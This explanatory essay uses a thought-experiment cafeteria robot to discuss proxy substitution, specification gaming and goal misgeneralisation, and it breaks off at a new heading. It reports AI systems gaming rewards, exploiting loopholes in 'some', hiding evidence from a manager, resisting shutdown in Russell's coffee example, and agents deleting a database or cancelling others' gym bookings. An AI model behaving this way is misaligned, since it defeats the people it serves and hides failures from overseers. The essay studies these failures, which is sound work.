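# Literal goals and proxy substitution: the cafeteria robot that maximises servings

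## The cafeteria robot and its count of servings

The cafeteria robot is a thought experiment about telling a machine to maximise a number that doesn't quite match what matters. The manager of a works cafeteria wants her diners to be well nourished. She can count the trays that cross the counter but has no practical way to observe nourishment, so she tells the robot that runs the kitchen to deliver as many servings as possible. The robot does this, and past a certain point the diners eat worse as the count rises. This is a standard worry about capable machines in AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it, because it can happen without any malfunction. The same problem also occurs outside machines. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) collected versions of it from economics, academia,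 machine learning and ecology, and argued that a single mechanism causes them all.

### One day in the kitchen

Suppose the cafeteria has two sittings at lunch and one in the evening, and about 250 people want a meal at each. On an ordinary day 200 trays go out per sitting, because 50 people see the queue and give up. (All the figures are invented.) On its first day, the robot plates the food before the first sitting and opens a second counter, and all 250 people eat. The count of servings and the number of people fed both rise by a quarter, so anyone watching would think the robot had understood the job.

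At the second sitting, everyone has a tray within minutes, but the robot can still raise its count by cutting the portion from 400 grams to 200. Of the 250 diners, 150 are still hungry and come back for another serving. The robot therefore serves 400 portions instead of 250, but hands out 80 kilograms of food instead of 100.

In the afternoon, the robot orders supplies for the evening. Rice and gravy cost less per tray than fish and beans, so the same money buys more servings. The robot serves 500 of them that evening, two per person, and nobody leaves hungry. Weighing the trays would not reveal a problem, since each diner gets a full 400 grams.

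By eight o'clock everyone has eaten. The robot still has stock and an hour until closing, so it hands out another 300 trays to people on their way home, a guard who already has three on his desk, and a meeting that ordered no food. Nearly all of this food goes in the bin. The counter adds one whenever the robot hands over a tray, so the manager's report for the day shows 1,450 servings, compared with 600 on an ordinary day.

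This story illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Well-nourished diners are the *intended outcome*, the result the manager wants. The *specification* is the goal as she stated it to the robot. She used words, but a specification can also be code or a *reward*, the number that training teaches a learning system to increase. If the robot had learned its job by trial and error, with one point for every tray, the count of servings would have been its reward. The number of servings delivered is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome.

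*Proxy substitution* means pursuing a proxy instead of the intended outcome. The robot did this from the moment it was instructed, because it was given only the count. The manager may do it later, perhaps on the morning she reads a count of 1,450 and is pleased. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) calls this second kind "surrogation", in which managers forget that their measures are imperfect stand-ins and treat them as identical to their goals.

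*Proxy drift* is the divergence of a proxy from the intended outcome as the proxy rises. The robot's count and the diners' nourishment rose together at the first sitting but diverged at the second, and by closing time serving another hundred trays did not improve anyone's diet. The best-known statement of this tendency is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. John and colleagues argue that whenever people reward or select on an imperfect proxy, they create pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal. They add that the divergence is often only partial, which fits the robot's day, since the evening diners still got a meal, though a poor one. A proxy can also be bad without drift. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on flawed scores in AI systems, points out that a proxy can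 have a large error close to the starting point, before anything has pushed the system far from its ordinary behaviour. If the human cooks had been serving rice and gravy all along, the count would have been a poor guide to nourishment even before the robot arrived.

The robot is an *optimiser*, anything that searches among options for the one that scores highest on a given measure. A manager who tries ten menus and keeps the one that gets the most trays served is also an optimiser. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three ways of optimising an AI model's output: adjusting the model's internal weights by training, generating many candidate answers and keeping the best-scoring ones, and rewriting the model's instructions. If the scorer rewards length without properly checking correctness, all three methods can produce padded answers without any understanding of the scorer's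 flaw. The cafeteria robot can likewise raise its count of servings without cunning or ill will, by trying things and keeping whatever increases the count.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely an optimiser searches. A robot that could only choose how fast to fill trays would have made no gains beyond those of the first sitting. This one could also change the portions, the supplier order and who received trays, and each of these gave it another possible way to raise the count.

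### Why anyone counts servings

The manager had ordinary reasons for choosing the tray count. Manheim lists low cost, available data, quick feedback and simplicity among the things people want from a metric, and a tray count does well on all of them. The till already produces it, the total is ready at closing time, and employees can easily understand and check it. Nourishment is harder to measure because its effects appear over months, in people who also eat at home.

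Manheim warns that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important, and gives an example from nutrition research. Asking people what they ate is relatively easy, but their answers are inaccurate and anyone can falsify them. Scientists can measure what they want to know more directly by recording actual food intake or testing the micronutrients in a person's body. A cafeteria could in principle do the same, but blood tests at the till would be unacceptable in practice.

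Some of the difficulty would remain even with a generous budget. Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) describes proxies as best attempts at capturing an abstract goal within limited time and resources, and gives the example of scientific journals. Ideally an editor would know whether other researchers will be able to replicate a study before accepting it, but that information does not exist yet. The manager has the same problem, because she must instruct the robot this morning and cannot yet know how healthy her diners will be next year. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further and suggests that people might always rely on proxies that are easy to define and measure, however much they refine the goals they give to machines.

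*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives an exact condition for when a proxy is good enough, in the case where the proxy is a test that an AI system's output can pass or fail. The test is *sound* for a goal when every output that passes it also satisfies the goal. Passing a sound test therefore establishes that the output meets the goal, regardless of how much work it took to pass.

The robot's first sitting passes the test "at least 250 servings at this sitting". So would a sitting at which 125 people took two half-portions each and the other 125 got nothing. The test is therefore unsound, because a sound test would pass only outputs that meet the real goal. A kitchen run by people might still use it for years without trouble, because cooks with ordinary habits and some regard for their customers seldom produce the sittings on which it fails. Its day-to-day usefulness depends on which outputs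 actually turn up, and an optimiser can change that. This seems to be the main reason why a manager's good experience with a count, however long, is weak evidence of how well the count will work for a machine with more options than her cooks had.

### Dropped trays and wrong lessons

The robot's behaviour from the second sitting onwards is *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the specification is a reward, this is usually called *reward hacking*. One of their examples is a robotic arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. Instead of picking the block up and placing it, which is fairly difficult,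 the arm flipped it over so that its bottom face was on top. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm, which had found a good way to get the reward.

Machines can also serve diners badly for reasons that have nothing to do with a poor choice of count. The simplest is an accident. The robot's gripper slips and forty trays land on the floor. Here the manager's instruction played no part, and a robot with a better grip would have done what she asked. (Usage varies on this word. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, count as an accident any unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, wrong objectives included, so on their usage the whole day in the cafeteria is one. They have a fictional robot of their own, an office cleaner that earns reward for an environment free of messes and might switch off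 its vision so as not to find any.)

*Goal misgeneralisation* is harder to tell apart from specification gaming. The specification is right, but the machine learns a different goal anyway. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the clearest example, an agent trained at the AI company DeepMind. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in a randomly chosen order that it does not know at the start. It earns a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere. During training it was paired with an "expert" bot that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot, which worked very well.

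The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still got around the obstacles well, but it followed the anti-expert and kept collecting negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward and so could in principle have noticed the mistake. Shah and colleagues stress that nobody had misspecified the reward, because the agent had only ever earned reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order. But during training, "visit the spheres in the correct order" and "follow your partner" produced the same behaviour, and nothing in the training data determined which the agent would learn. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the feedback is incorrect in specification gaming, whereas in misgeneralisation it is correct but leaves more than one goal open.

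The same team also ran an experiment similar to the dropped trays. They turned the agent's view of the world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure of competence, and it hurt the agent's reward less than following the anti-expert did. An agent that stands still or wanders at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert led to a large negative total.

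The cafeteria example would show goal misgeneralisation only if the manager had a better measure than the count of servings. Suppose a dietitian grades every meal correctly and the robot's reward is the grade. The robot trains beside an excellent head cook and earns top marks every day by copying her. She then retires, and her successor deep-fries everything. The robot copies him just as efficiently, and its grades fall.

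The machine's own score gives a rough way to tell the cases apart. The robot that pressed trays on the guard had a high score but fed diners badly. The robot with the slipping gripper and the robot that copied the new cook both had bad scores, but only the second was still doing something competently. The distinction matters because the cases need different fixes. A better gripper ends the accidents. For the spheres agent, one suggestion in *Goal Misgeneralization* is training with a wider range of partners. Neither fix would help the manager who asked for servings. More competence can even make things worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains this for a system that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model would probably reduce clumsy failures, but if the reward model has a systematic bias, the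 system would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

A real case may fit more than one category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a person can specify a goal imperfectly and the machine can then also generalise it badly. How an event is classified also depends on how the counter works. If the count goes up whenever a tray leaves the gripper, a robot that learns to fling trays on the floor is not doing so by accident, because each flung tray adds to the count.

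Gaming is also hard to distinguish from good work. The robot came up with both the second counter and the trays for the guard. Krakovna and colleagues similarly compare the flipped Lego block with Move 37, which surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the Go program AlphaGo's game against the champion Lee Sedol. They place such unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say they have no objective way to distinguish them. An optimiser finds desirable and undesirable solutions by the same kind of search, so a manager cannot keep the second counter and rule out the rest just by asking for less ingenuity.

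Not every imperfect specification ends badly. The manager's instruction was as imperfect at the first sitting as at closing time, yet at the first sitting it got lunch to 50 more people. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, warns that even subtle errors in a specification can yield unacceptable results when a system optimises rigidly for the literal wording. Its example is a chatbot that learns to pander because its training rewarded saying things that users approve of. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives both good and bad outcomes in a formal model. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy brings about catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little information people can convey, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently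 constrained agent does better than the status quo. It remains an open question when the gap between the count and its purpose causes harm, and for which machines.

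## What a literal instruction leaves out, and whether a clever machine would fill it in

Suppose the manager gives a human cook the same instruction, "Serve as many meals as possible." He plates the food early and opens a second counter, just as the robot did. But he doesn't go on to halve the portions, and he knows without being told that she doesn't want a fourth tray on the guard's desk. If he did these things and defended himself by repeating her words, she would assume that he was joking or angry with her. The cook and the robot received the same instruction, so the cook's restraint must have come from something other than its wording.

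### What the cook hears

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of how this works. He distinguished what a sentence literally means, which depends on its words and grammar, from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Listeners assume that the speaker is cooperating, which involves trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. They then work out what she must have in mind if that is so. Grice called this extra content *implicature*, which *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) defines as an unspoken inference from an utterance.

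The word "some" is the standard example. "Some of the diners finished their fish" normally conveys that others did not, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. The speaker can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradicting herself, which suggests that she had implied "not all" without literally saying it.

The manager's instruction is similar. Taken literally, "as many as possible" covers everything the building, the budget and the supplier's catalogue allow. The cook takes it to mean something much narrower, roughly "as many as you can with the usual food, in the usual portions, for the people who have come to eat". He infers this from knowing why a manager would say it just before a rush. The queue is long and people are giving up, so she wants him to be quick. He probably isn't aware of making the inference.

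Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, make the same point with a request for coffee. A friend will pour a cup from the pot or buy one from a shop. He will not bring raw beans or take a stranger's cup, even though nobody told him not to. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay on how machines might handle requests, lists more than a dozen questions that a helper must somehow settle before acting on the request. They include whose coffee it is, whether to bring cups, whether the helper may freeze the coffee to avoid spills, and whether a downloaded photograph of a cup of coffee would do.

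Even people sometimes lack the shared background that an instruction relies on. A cook who recently worked in a hospital, where small, frequent meals are normal, might cut the portions in good faith. His only mistake would be about what this manager wanted, and a short conversation would correct it.

### Contracts with missing terms

Economists who study contracts would tell the manager not to expect to write everything down. The parties to a contract cannot foresee every contingency, drafting takes time, and an outsider cannot later verify some of what they care about, such as how much trouble a cook takes over a sauce. A catering contract might set the price per meal and the standard of hygiene but leave out what happens if the freezer fails, or whether a meal thrown away uneaten counts as a meal.

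Such contracts mostly work anyway, because other things fill the gaps. If the caterer billed for the binned trays and the manager refused to pay, a court could supply the missing term from the custom of the trade or from what reasonable parties would have agreed. Few caterers would let the dispute reach court, since they know what a customer considers unfair and want her to renew the contract. In 2019 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI. They compared a machine's reward to an incomplete contract between the designer and the machine, and stressed that human contracts can work despite being incomplete because law and culture supply implied terms. A machine that only maximises its reward has nothing comparable unless its designers build it in.

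This comparison makes the manager look less foolish. Her instruction to the robot was no vaguer than those she gives her staff every day. Her mistake was giving it to a robot that did not fill in what she left out.

### Midas, Wiener and the burning building

People were telling stories about this mistake long before robots existed. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and lost his bread, his wine and his daughter. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, read this as a story about language as well as greed. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but he could not list every restriction on his wish in advance. They group him with Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetched water until it flooded the house.

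Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied the warning to real machinery in 1960. He argued that if people give a machine a purpose and cannot effectively interfere once it is running, they had better be quite sure it is the purpose they really want. The condition about interference matters because a manager who walks through the kitchen during the second sitting can restore the portions to their original size, with perhaps half an hour lost. Wiener's warning matters most for machines that work too fast for her to correct, out of her sight, or in ways that nobody can reverse.

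The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls this "the old King Midas problem" in an interview for *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016). Conn illustrates it with a domestic robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner. There is no meat in the house, so the robot cooks the owner's cat. Russell says that it is hard for people to know what they want, and that a request is evidence of it but not "ground truth". He doesn't conclude that people should word their wishes more carefully. A good robot would have asked Midas about his food, drink and relatives before acting.

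The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite approach and asked what a perfectly worded wish would have to contain. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It is not sentient and does not accept English. Its owner is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He holds up a photograph so that the device's scanners can identify her, and sets it to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, and the blast hurls her body high into the air, away from the centre of the building.

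If the owner rules out explosions, his mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. He could rule out falls too, but Yudkowsky argues that the patches would have no obvious end, because each one forbids a single route and the Pump takes another that the owner didn't think of. The wish also sounds safer than it is because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the possibility doesn't occur to anyone choosing the words.

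Yudkowsky then lists what the owner cares about. The owner wants his mother alive, unburnt and preferably not traumatised. He would accept the family dog's death if it saved her, though he would rather the dog lived, and he might have to think about whether to sacrifice a convicted murderer. These judgements come from a finite but very large set of values, any of which could matter depending on how the wish is fulfilled. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

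That may be right about the Outcome Pump, but it is too strong as a claim about machines in general. The Pump can bring about any future that physics permits, provided it isn't too improbable, and nothing in it favours ordinary ones. The robot at the first sitting could only work faster, and it produced a good lunch without the manager supplying any morality. Yudkowsky allows for this by putting genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent" in a separate class. How much an instruction must contain seems to depend on how many ways the machine can find to meet the goal, and on whether it supplies any of the missing judgement itself.

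### Requests and objectives

The owner of the Outcome Pump shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck as he presses Enter. The shout has no effect because the Pump never received any words, so it would be odd to say that it took his words too literally.

"Literal" therefore covers two different situations. A literal-minded cook interprets the manager's instruction, but badly, because he goes no further than its words. If the cafeteria robot learned its job by trial and error, with a point for every tray, it never received the instruction, only the count. "Deliver as many servings as possible" is then an English description of what the counter rewards. An engineer who read the counter's code would guess at once that somebody wanted people fed, but training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the count, with no such guess involved.

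*Fetch The Coffee!* illustrates the difference with two imaginary robots. The "Javan Roomba" is a cup holder on wheels that approaches on command. Its programmers settled nearly every question about coffee in advance, and it cannot freeze the coffee because it has no means of doing so. The "Promethean Servant" can act on requests nobody trained it for, such as fetching coffee, asking Sandra whether the two o'clock meeting is still on, or finding a cure for Alzheimer's. The essay objects that a well-known argument about dangerous machines conflates the two. The reader pictures a servant that parses an English sentence, while the mathematics describes a simple machine that executes a fixed objective. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the cafeteria robot, which the manager instructs like a servant even though it behaves as if it could only count servings.

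Somebody who interprets a request can produce a bad result without having misunderstood it. Suppose the manager asks a kitchen porter to wipe some tables before he leaves, and he wipes two and goes home. According to Choi and colleagues, the porter can exploit a loophole like this only if he has a goal of his own, infers the manager's goal, recognises that the two conflict, and recognises that her words are ambiguous.

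Commentators on John and colleagues' paper about proxies have argued that such cases don't fit its account, in which someone whose goal is hard to convey or observe substitutes a measurable one. The manager had no such difficulty, since anyone can see whether the tables are clean. The difference also affects what would help her. Adding clauses ("at least six tables, with a clean cloth") gives a determined porter more wording to exploit. Telling him "You know what I mean" might work, because he does know, but it would achieve nothing with a machine that maximises a count.

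### The objection that a clever machine would understand

Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, reports a question that people usually ask when she explains this kind of worry, which she does often as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. How could a model be smart enough to carry out an elaborate harmful plan, but dumb enough not to understand that nobody wants it? Spelled out, the argument behind the question is:

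1. A machine capable enough to be dangerous can work out what people mean by their instructions.
2. A machine that works out what people mean will act accordingly.
3. So a machine that takes its instructions literally is not capable enough to be dangerous.

If the premises about understanding and compliance are both true, only stupid machines would take instructions too literally, and engineers would fix the problem as they made machines cleverer.

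*Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a public debate with Russell in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, gave a version of this. Russell had described a toy decision problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best strategy for fetching the coffee includes pressing that button. LeCun replied that this would matter only in a fantasy world where engineers were clever enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

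LeCun's reply is mostly about the designers. He says that competent people would not leave such a gap in a machine's objective without safeguards, but he doesn't say that the machine would fill it. The study of contracts gives some reason to doubt his claim, since competent lawyers often leave gaps. Engineers can test a machine and correct it, but this helps only if the tests reveal the fault before it causes harm.

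*Fetch The Coffee!* offers a better version of the argument, which concerns the machine. Nobody has programmed the Promethean Servant with answers to all those questions about coffee, so it must work them out from general principles. It uses these to conclude that it shouldn't freeze the coffee or travel via Timbuktu. It would be strange if the same principles led it to conclude that killing someone on the way is fine. The essay cautiously concludes that it may be harder than people expect to build a generally intelligent machine without at least some safeguards emerging automatically.

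A commenter on the essay replied that it misplaces the problem. The Servant fetches coffee only as a means to its real objective, which is something like satisfying requests, a goal its designers had to define somehow. It could understand every request perfectly and still do something appalling to satisfy more of them, such as engineering a new race of beings whose requests are easy to satisfy. Similarly, a cafeteria robot whose reward is the manager's satisfaction score would know exactly what she meant by "meals", but it might also learn that her score is higher on days when she doesn't see the bins, and start hiding them from her.

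Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, based his defence of the premise about compliance on how a superintelligent machine would work. He expected it to test every plan against an enormous amount of background knowledge, in the form of "weak constraints". Each weak constraint pulls the decision in some direction without having to be fully satisfied, and the machine chooses the plan that best fits them all. A great many constraints about hunger, waste and managers' wishes would have to fail independently and at the same time before the robot could conclude that trays on a guard's desk count as feeding people. Loosemore complained that the frightening scenarios all involve a machine that cannot use context in this way, so failure is built in.

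Loosemore's critics replied that a machine could notice a conflict between its goal and its programmers' wishes and still pursue the goal. Whether it would do so depends largely on its architecture. If the same machinery both understands people and selects plans, as Loosemore proposed, it is hard to see how a literal goal could override everything else the machine knows. If the goal is separate from that machinery, the machine can use all its knowledge of people to pursue it. The two sides seem to differ mainly on this point, and argument alone cannot settle it, because engineers could build either kind of machine.

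### Knowing what people want without wanting it

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, put the standard reply into the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He accepts that a clever machine would understand what its programmers meant, but not that it would therefore do it. In the central passage, which Barnett (2023) quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argues that the programmers understand human values imperfectly when they write the machine's goal, and that this imperfect understanding goes on causing the machine's actions long after the machine has become smart enough to understand the values fully. Adding an instruction to switch to what they really meant once the machine is clever enough to know would have the same problem, because they have to write that instruction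 in code too, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to know what they meant by it.

As Barnett points out, the genie in this argument obeys its instructions. It pursues exactly the objective it was given and does not care what the person who gave it intended. MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett also quotes, offers a human parallel. People can understand the process that created them without adopting its purposes. They have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

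Such a robot could accurately describe what the manager wants for her diners and still hand the guard a fourth tray. It could even use what it knows about people to raise the count, for example by working out how much salt brings diners back for another half-portion. Dragan adds that a system pursuing a goal it knows people don't want has an incentive to deceive them. By contrast, a robot that believed the manager wanted trays in the bin would put them there in full view, and she would have plenty of chances to correct it.

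The reply shows that a machine could understand what an instruction means and still not do it, but not that this would usually happen. That depends on where the machine's aims come from. A cook who knows what the manager means normally does it, partly because of his wages and his pride. Someone who favours the objection can therefore still argue that, given how engineers actually build AI systems, a machine that understands what is meant will usually do it. Language models have given that claim some support.

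Barnett's essay, published about seven months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, is about *value identification*, the problem of producing a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. A machine that understands human values is not enough, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett argues that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the problem, because it generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He concludes that people could ask a later model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a specification about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He explicitly does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

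Barnett counts this as evidence against the way MIRI's researchers used to present the problem. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse gets a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron, or at anything similar. In his view, human values are so complex that machines must learn them, because nobody can write them all down, but we can infer little from that complexity about whether the rest of the problem is hard.

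In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay about the Outcome Pump. He denied ever arguing that a superintelligence would find it difficult to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the essay is about how much has to go into an AI's goals. He and Barnett therefore agree that a very capable machine would understand people, but they disagree about how much it helps that people can ask the machine what it understands.

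A language model would surely help the manager. If it read the record of the robot's day, it would probably flag the guard's trays at once, and she could let it approve servings in place of the counter. But a judge that is right about ordinary lunches may be wrong about very strange ones, and a robot built to maximise approved servings would tend to seek out strange ones. The judge's answers may also depend on how the manager words the question. Dragan describes asking a model whether, if really improving people's lives were very costly, it would do something that merely made them think they were happy. The model answered yes when she asked only for a yes or no, but when she also asked for an explanation, it answered no, because the result would be fake. She considers asking the model a promising direction, but says there is not yet a way to extract what it has learned about people's wishes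 and make that the target of optimisation. Her example is from 2024, and newer models may well be more consistent.

### Where the good behaviour comes from

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that language models tend to do what people mean because they imitate human writing. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, they learn to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of that writing, and the predictions then serve as their behaviour. When people in the text ask for coffee, other people don't bring them raw beans, and the model learns to respond the same way. Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a language model's skilful output to imitation, though he admits that the numbers behind the figure are a guess. If he is broadly right, the premise about compliance is roughly true of these models, but they comply because of what they imitate, and greater intelligence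 would not by itself produce the same result.

Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to take over, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). It would learn from reward instead of imitating text. Watching people would teach it a great deal but give it no reason to act like them. In his example, an observer without social instincts watches a man called Ahmed queue and learns that queueing is possible and that Ahmed gets an ice cream after a few minutes. The observer will join the queue only if he already wants ice cream. The machine's goals would come from a reward function that programmers would write in a language such as Python. That code would shape the goals regardless of what the programmers had meant. The cafeteria robot has the same problem with its counter, and Byrnes expects such literal failures to "come roaring back".

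Byrnes imagines a critic who points out that developers commonly train language models, after pretraining, with a reward that is itself a model of which answers people consider good. The critic asks why brain-like AGI couldn't have the same kind of reward. Byrnes answers that this training only nudges a language model towards some of the behaviour it already has, and that developers often add a penalty to stop it from changing too much. In brain-like AGI, the reward would have to build all the behaviour from scratch. That takes much stronger optimisation, which tends to find cases that the reward model gets wrong. The critic objects that when this happens to a language model, it just starts printing "bean bean bean", which is harmless. Byrnes thinks this is because today's methods of learning from reward are weak, and that a more powerful method would produce a competent agent with strange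 goals.

Nobody has built brain-like AGI, so this is a forecast, and people who expect language models to keep improving don't have to accept it. But Byrnes also makes a claim about language models that researchers can check. Developers now train them with rewards on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that passes tests. He argues that this selects for success by any means and can erode the decent habits the models learned from human text. If so, language models should become less inclined to do what people mean as developers use more of this training, unless developers counteract the effect.

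### What language models do with "some"

Choi and colleagues tested understanding and compliance separately. In their simplest experiment, a language model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings. The researchers instructed it to keep as many as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". Handing over several rings counted as compliance, handing over none as refusal, and handing over only one as using a loophole. The researchers also asked each model, in a multiple-choice question, whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

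Every model except three of the smaller ones answered this question correctly every time. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to hand over more than one. In one trial with pencils, Llama wrote in its reasoning that "some" was ambiguous and chose the smallest reading to keep more pencils. Choi and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not accurately explain why a model acts as it does.

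The models that used the loophole did so less shrewdly than a person would. They handed over one object even when they had 10,000, and the price of the objects made no difference, though a person would probably be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars. The researchers also used 36 short stories from earlier research on people. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add a single sheet. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

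Another experiment used rules of the form "A and B or C", whose meaning depends on how the parts are grouped. In a card game, the stronger models tended to choose whichever grouping earned them more points, though even the best were far from doing so every time. The tax law version is harder to interpret because many models predicted that the government would prefer people to pay less tax. Some cited the Laffer curve, the idea that high rates can reduce revenue. A model that picks the lower rate on that basis may be doing what it predicts the government would prefer.

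In the experiment with "some", several models understood the request and did not do what the user meant. This is weaker evidence against the premise about compliance than it first appears, because the researchers had given the models a competing goal. A model that kept its rings was following one instruction at the expense of another, as a shop assistant might if his employer had told him to part with as little stock as possible. The experiment doesn't show that a language model would be literal with a manager who simply asked it to get lunch out. It is closer to the cafeteria story, in which the manager tells the robot to maximise a number. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

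Models do fairly well when their main task is to work out what someone wants. *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025) tested how well language-model agents and human participants inferred a partner's instructions and acted on them. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with worked examples in its prompt, scored about 7 per cent higher than the participants at choosing the best action. With a different prompt, the same model often chose actions that were feasible but not the best. Agents based on DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than people, and those based on the smaller Gemma 3 did worse still.

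Raghavan and Schneier are more sceptical and dispute the premise about understanding. They write of AI in September 2026 that grasping the unstated context that makes a request sensible is "not yet among its skills". They cite an agent that hit a snag in a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups, and another that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. These cases, like the evidence that current models game their tests, show systems acting against people's intentions, but not that the systems failed to understand those intentions. The gym agent may not have registered that its user would object, or it may have known and chosen its plan without using that knowledge. The results of Choi and colleagues suggest that one shouldn't simply assume a misunderstanding.

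Schneier (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, says that no benchmark yet scores whether a system does what its user meant. He and Raghavan propose one, the "Genie coefficient". He expects models to get better at doing what users mean, as they have at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The score would be more informative alongside a separate test of whether the model knew what the user wanted. If an agent cancelled other gym members' bookings because it didn't realise those members mattered, it needs more context, but if it knew and cancelled them anyway, it needs a different objective.

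## How well servings track nutrition in real cafeterias

The manager's count of servings can rise without leaving anyone better fed, because several steps separate the kitchen from a diner's health. The kitchen puts out some of the food it cooks, diners take some of that, and they eat part of what they take. Over months or years, what they eat there and elsewhere affects their health.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A batch of beans may sit in the kitchen until closing time. Diners may walk past the salad, or take it and throw it away. They may also eat everything and still be badly nourished, as the robot's evening diners would be after a few months of rice and gravy. Counting early takes little effort, but more can go wrong after the count. The robot's counter goes up when it hands over a tray, so it measures what diners take but not what they eat or how well it nourishes them.

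US schools are a good place to check how much this matters, because researchers there have weighed and photographed thousands of children's lunches before and after the meal.

### What school kitchens count

School kitchens count meals. The Institute of Child Nutrition's *Meals Per Labor Hour*, a training lesson for kitchen managers, measures productivity by the number of meals served per hour of paid work. In its worked example, a kitchen serves 8,465 meals in 693 hours, or about 12 meals per hour. In *Labor Productivity Standards in Texas School Foodservice Operations*, Sherrin, Bednar and Kwon (2009) analysed answers from 105 directors of school food services about which measures they used. About three-quarters used meals per labour hour. Only 11 used servings per labour hour, which is closer to the robot's count.

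When totalling meals, 43 of the directors counted two breakfasts as one meal, 20 counted every breakfast as a meal, and 17 counted three breakfasts as one. Two districts could therefore serve the same food with the same staff and report quite different productivity.

A kitchen can also raise its meals per labour hour without feeding anyone better. In the training lesson, a kitchen goes from 12 to 14 by cutting staff time from 33 hours a day to 29. For kitchens that serve more than 800 meals, the lesson's guidelines are 21 to 23 meals per labour hour if they rely on processed food, but only 18 to 20 if they prepare some food from raw ingredients. Managers who follow the guidelines will allow for this difference, but a director who compared two schools on meals per labour hour alone would favour the one that uses more processed food.

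Meals per labour hour is still a useful measure, mainly for deciding how many staff a kitchen needs. The Institute of Child Nutrition lists 12 key indicators for school kitchens, covering meals, money, stock and staff, but none measures how much the children eat.

### A rule about what goes on the tray

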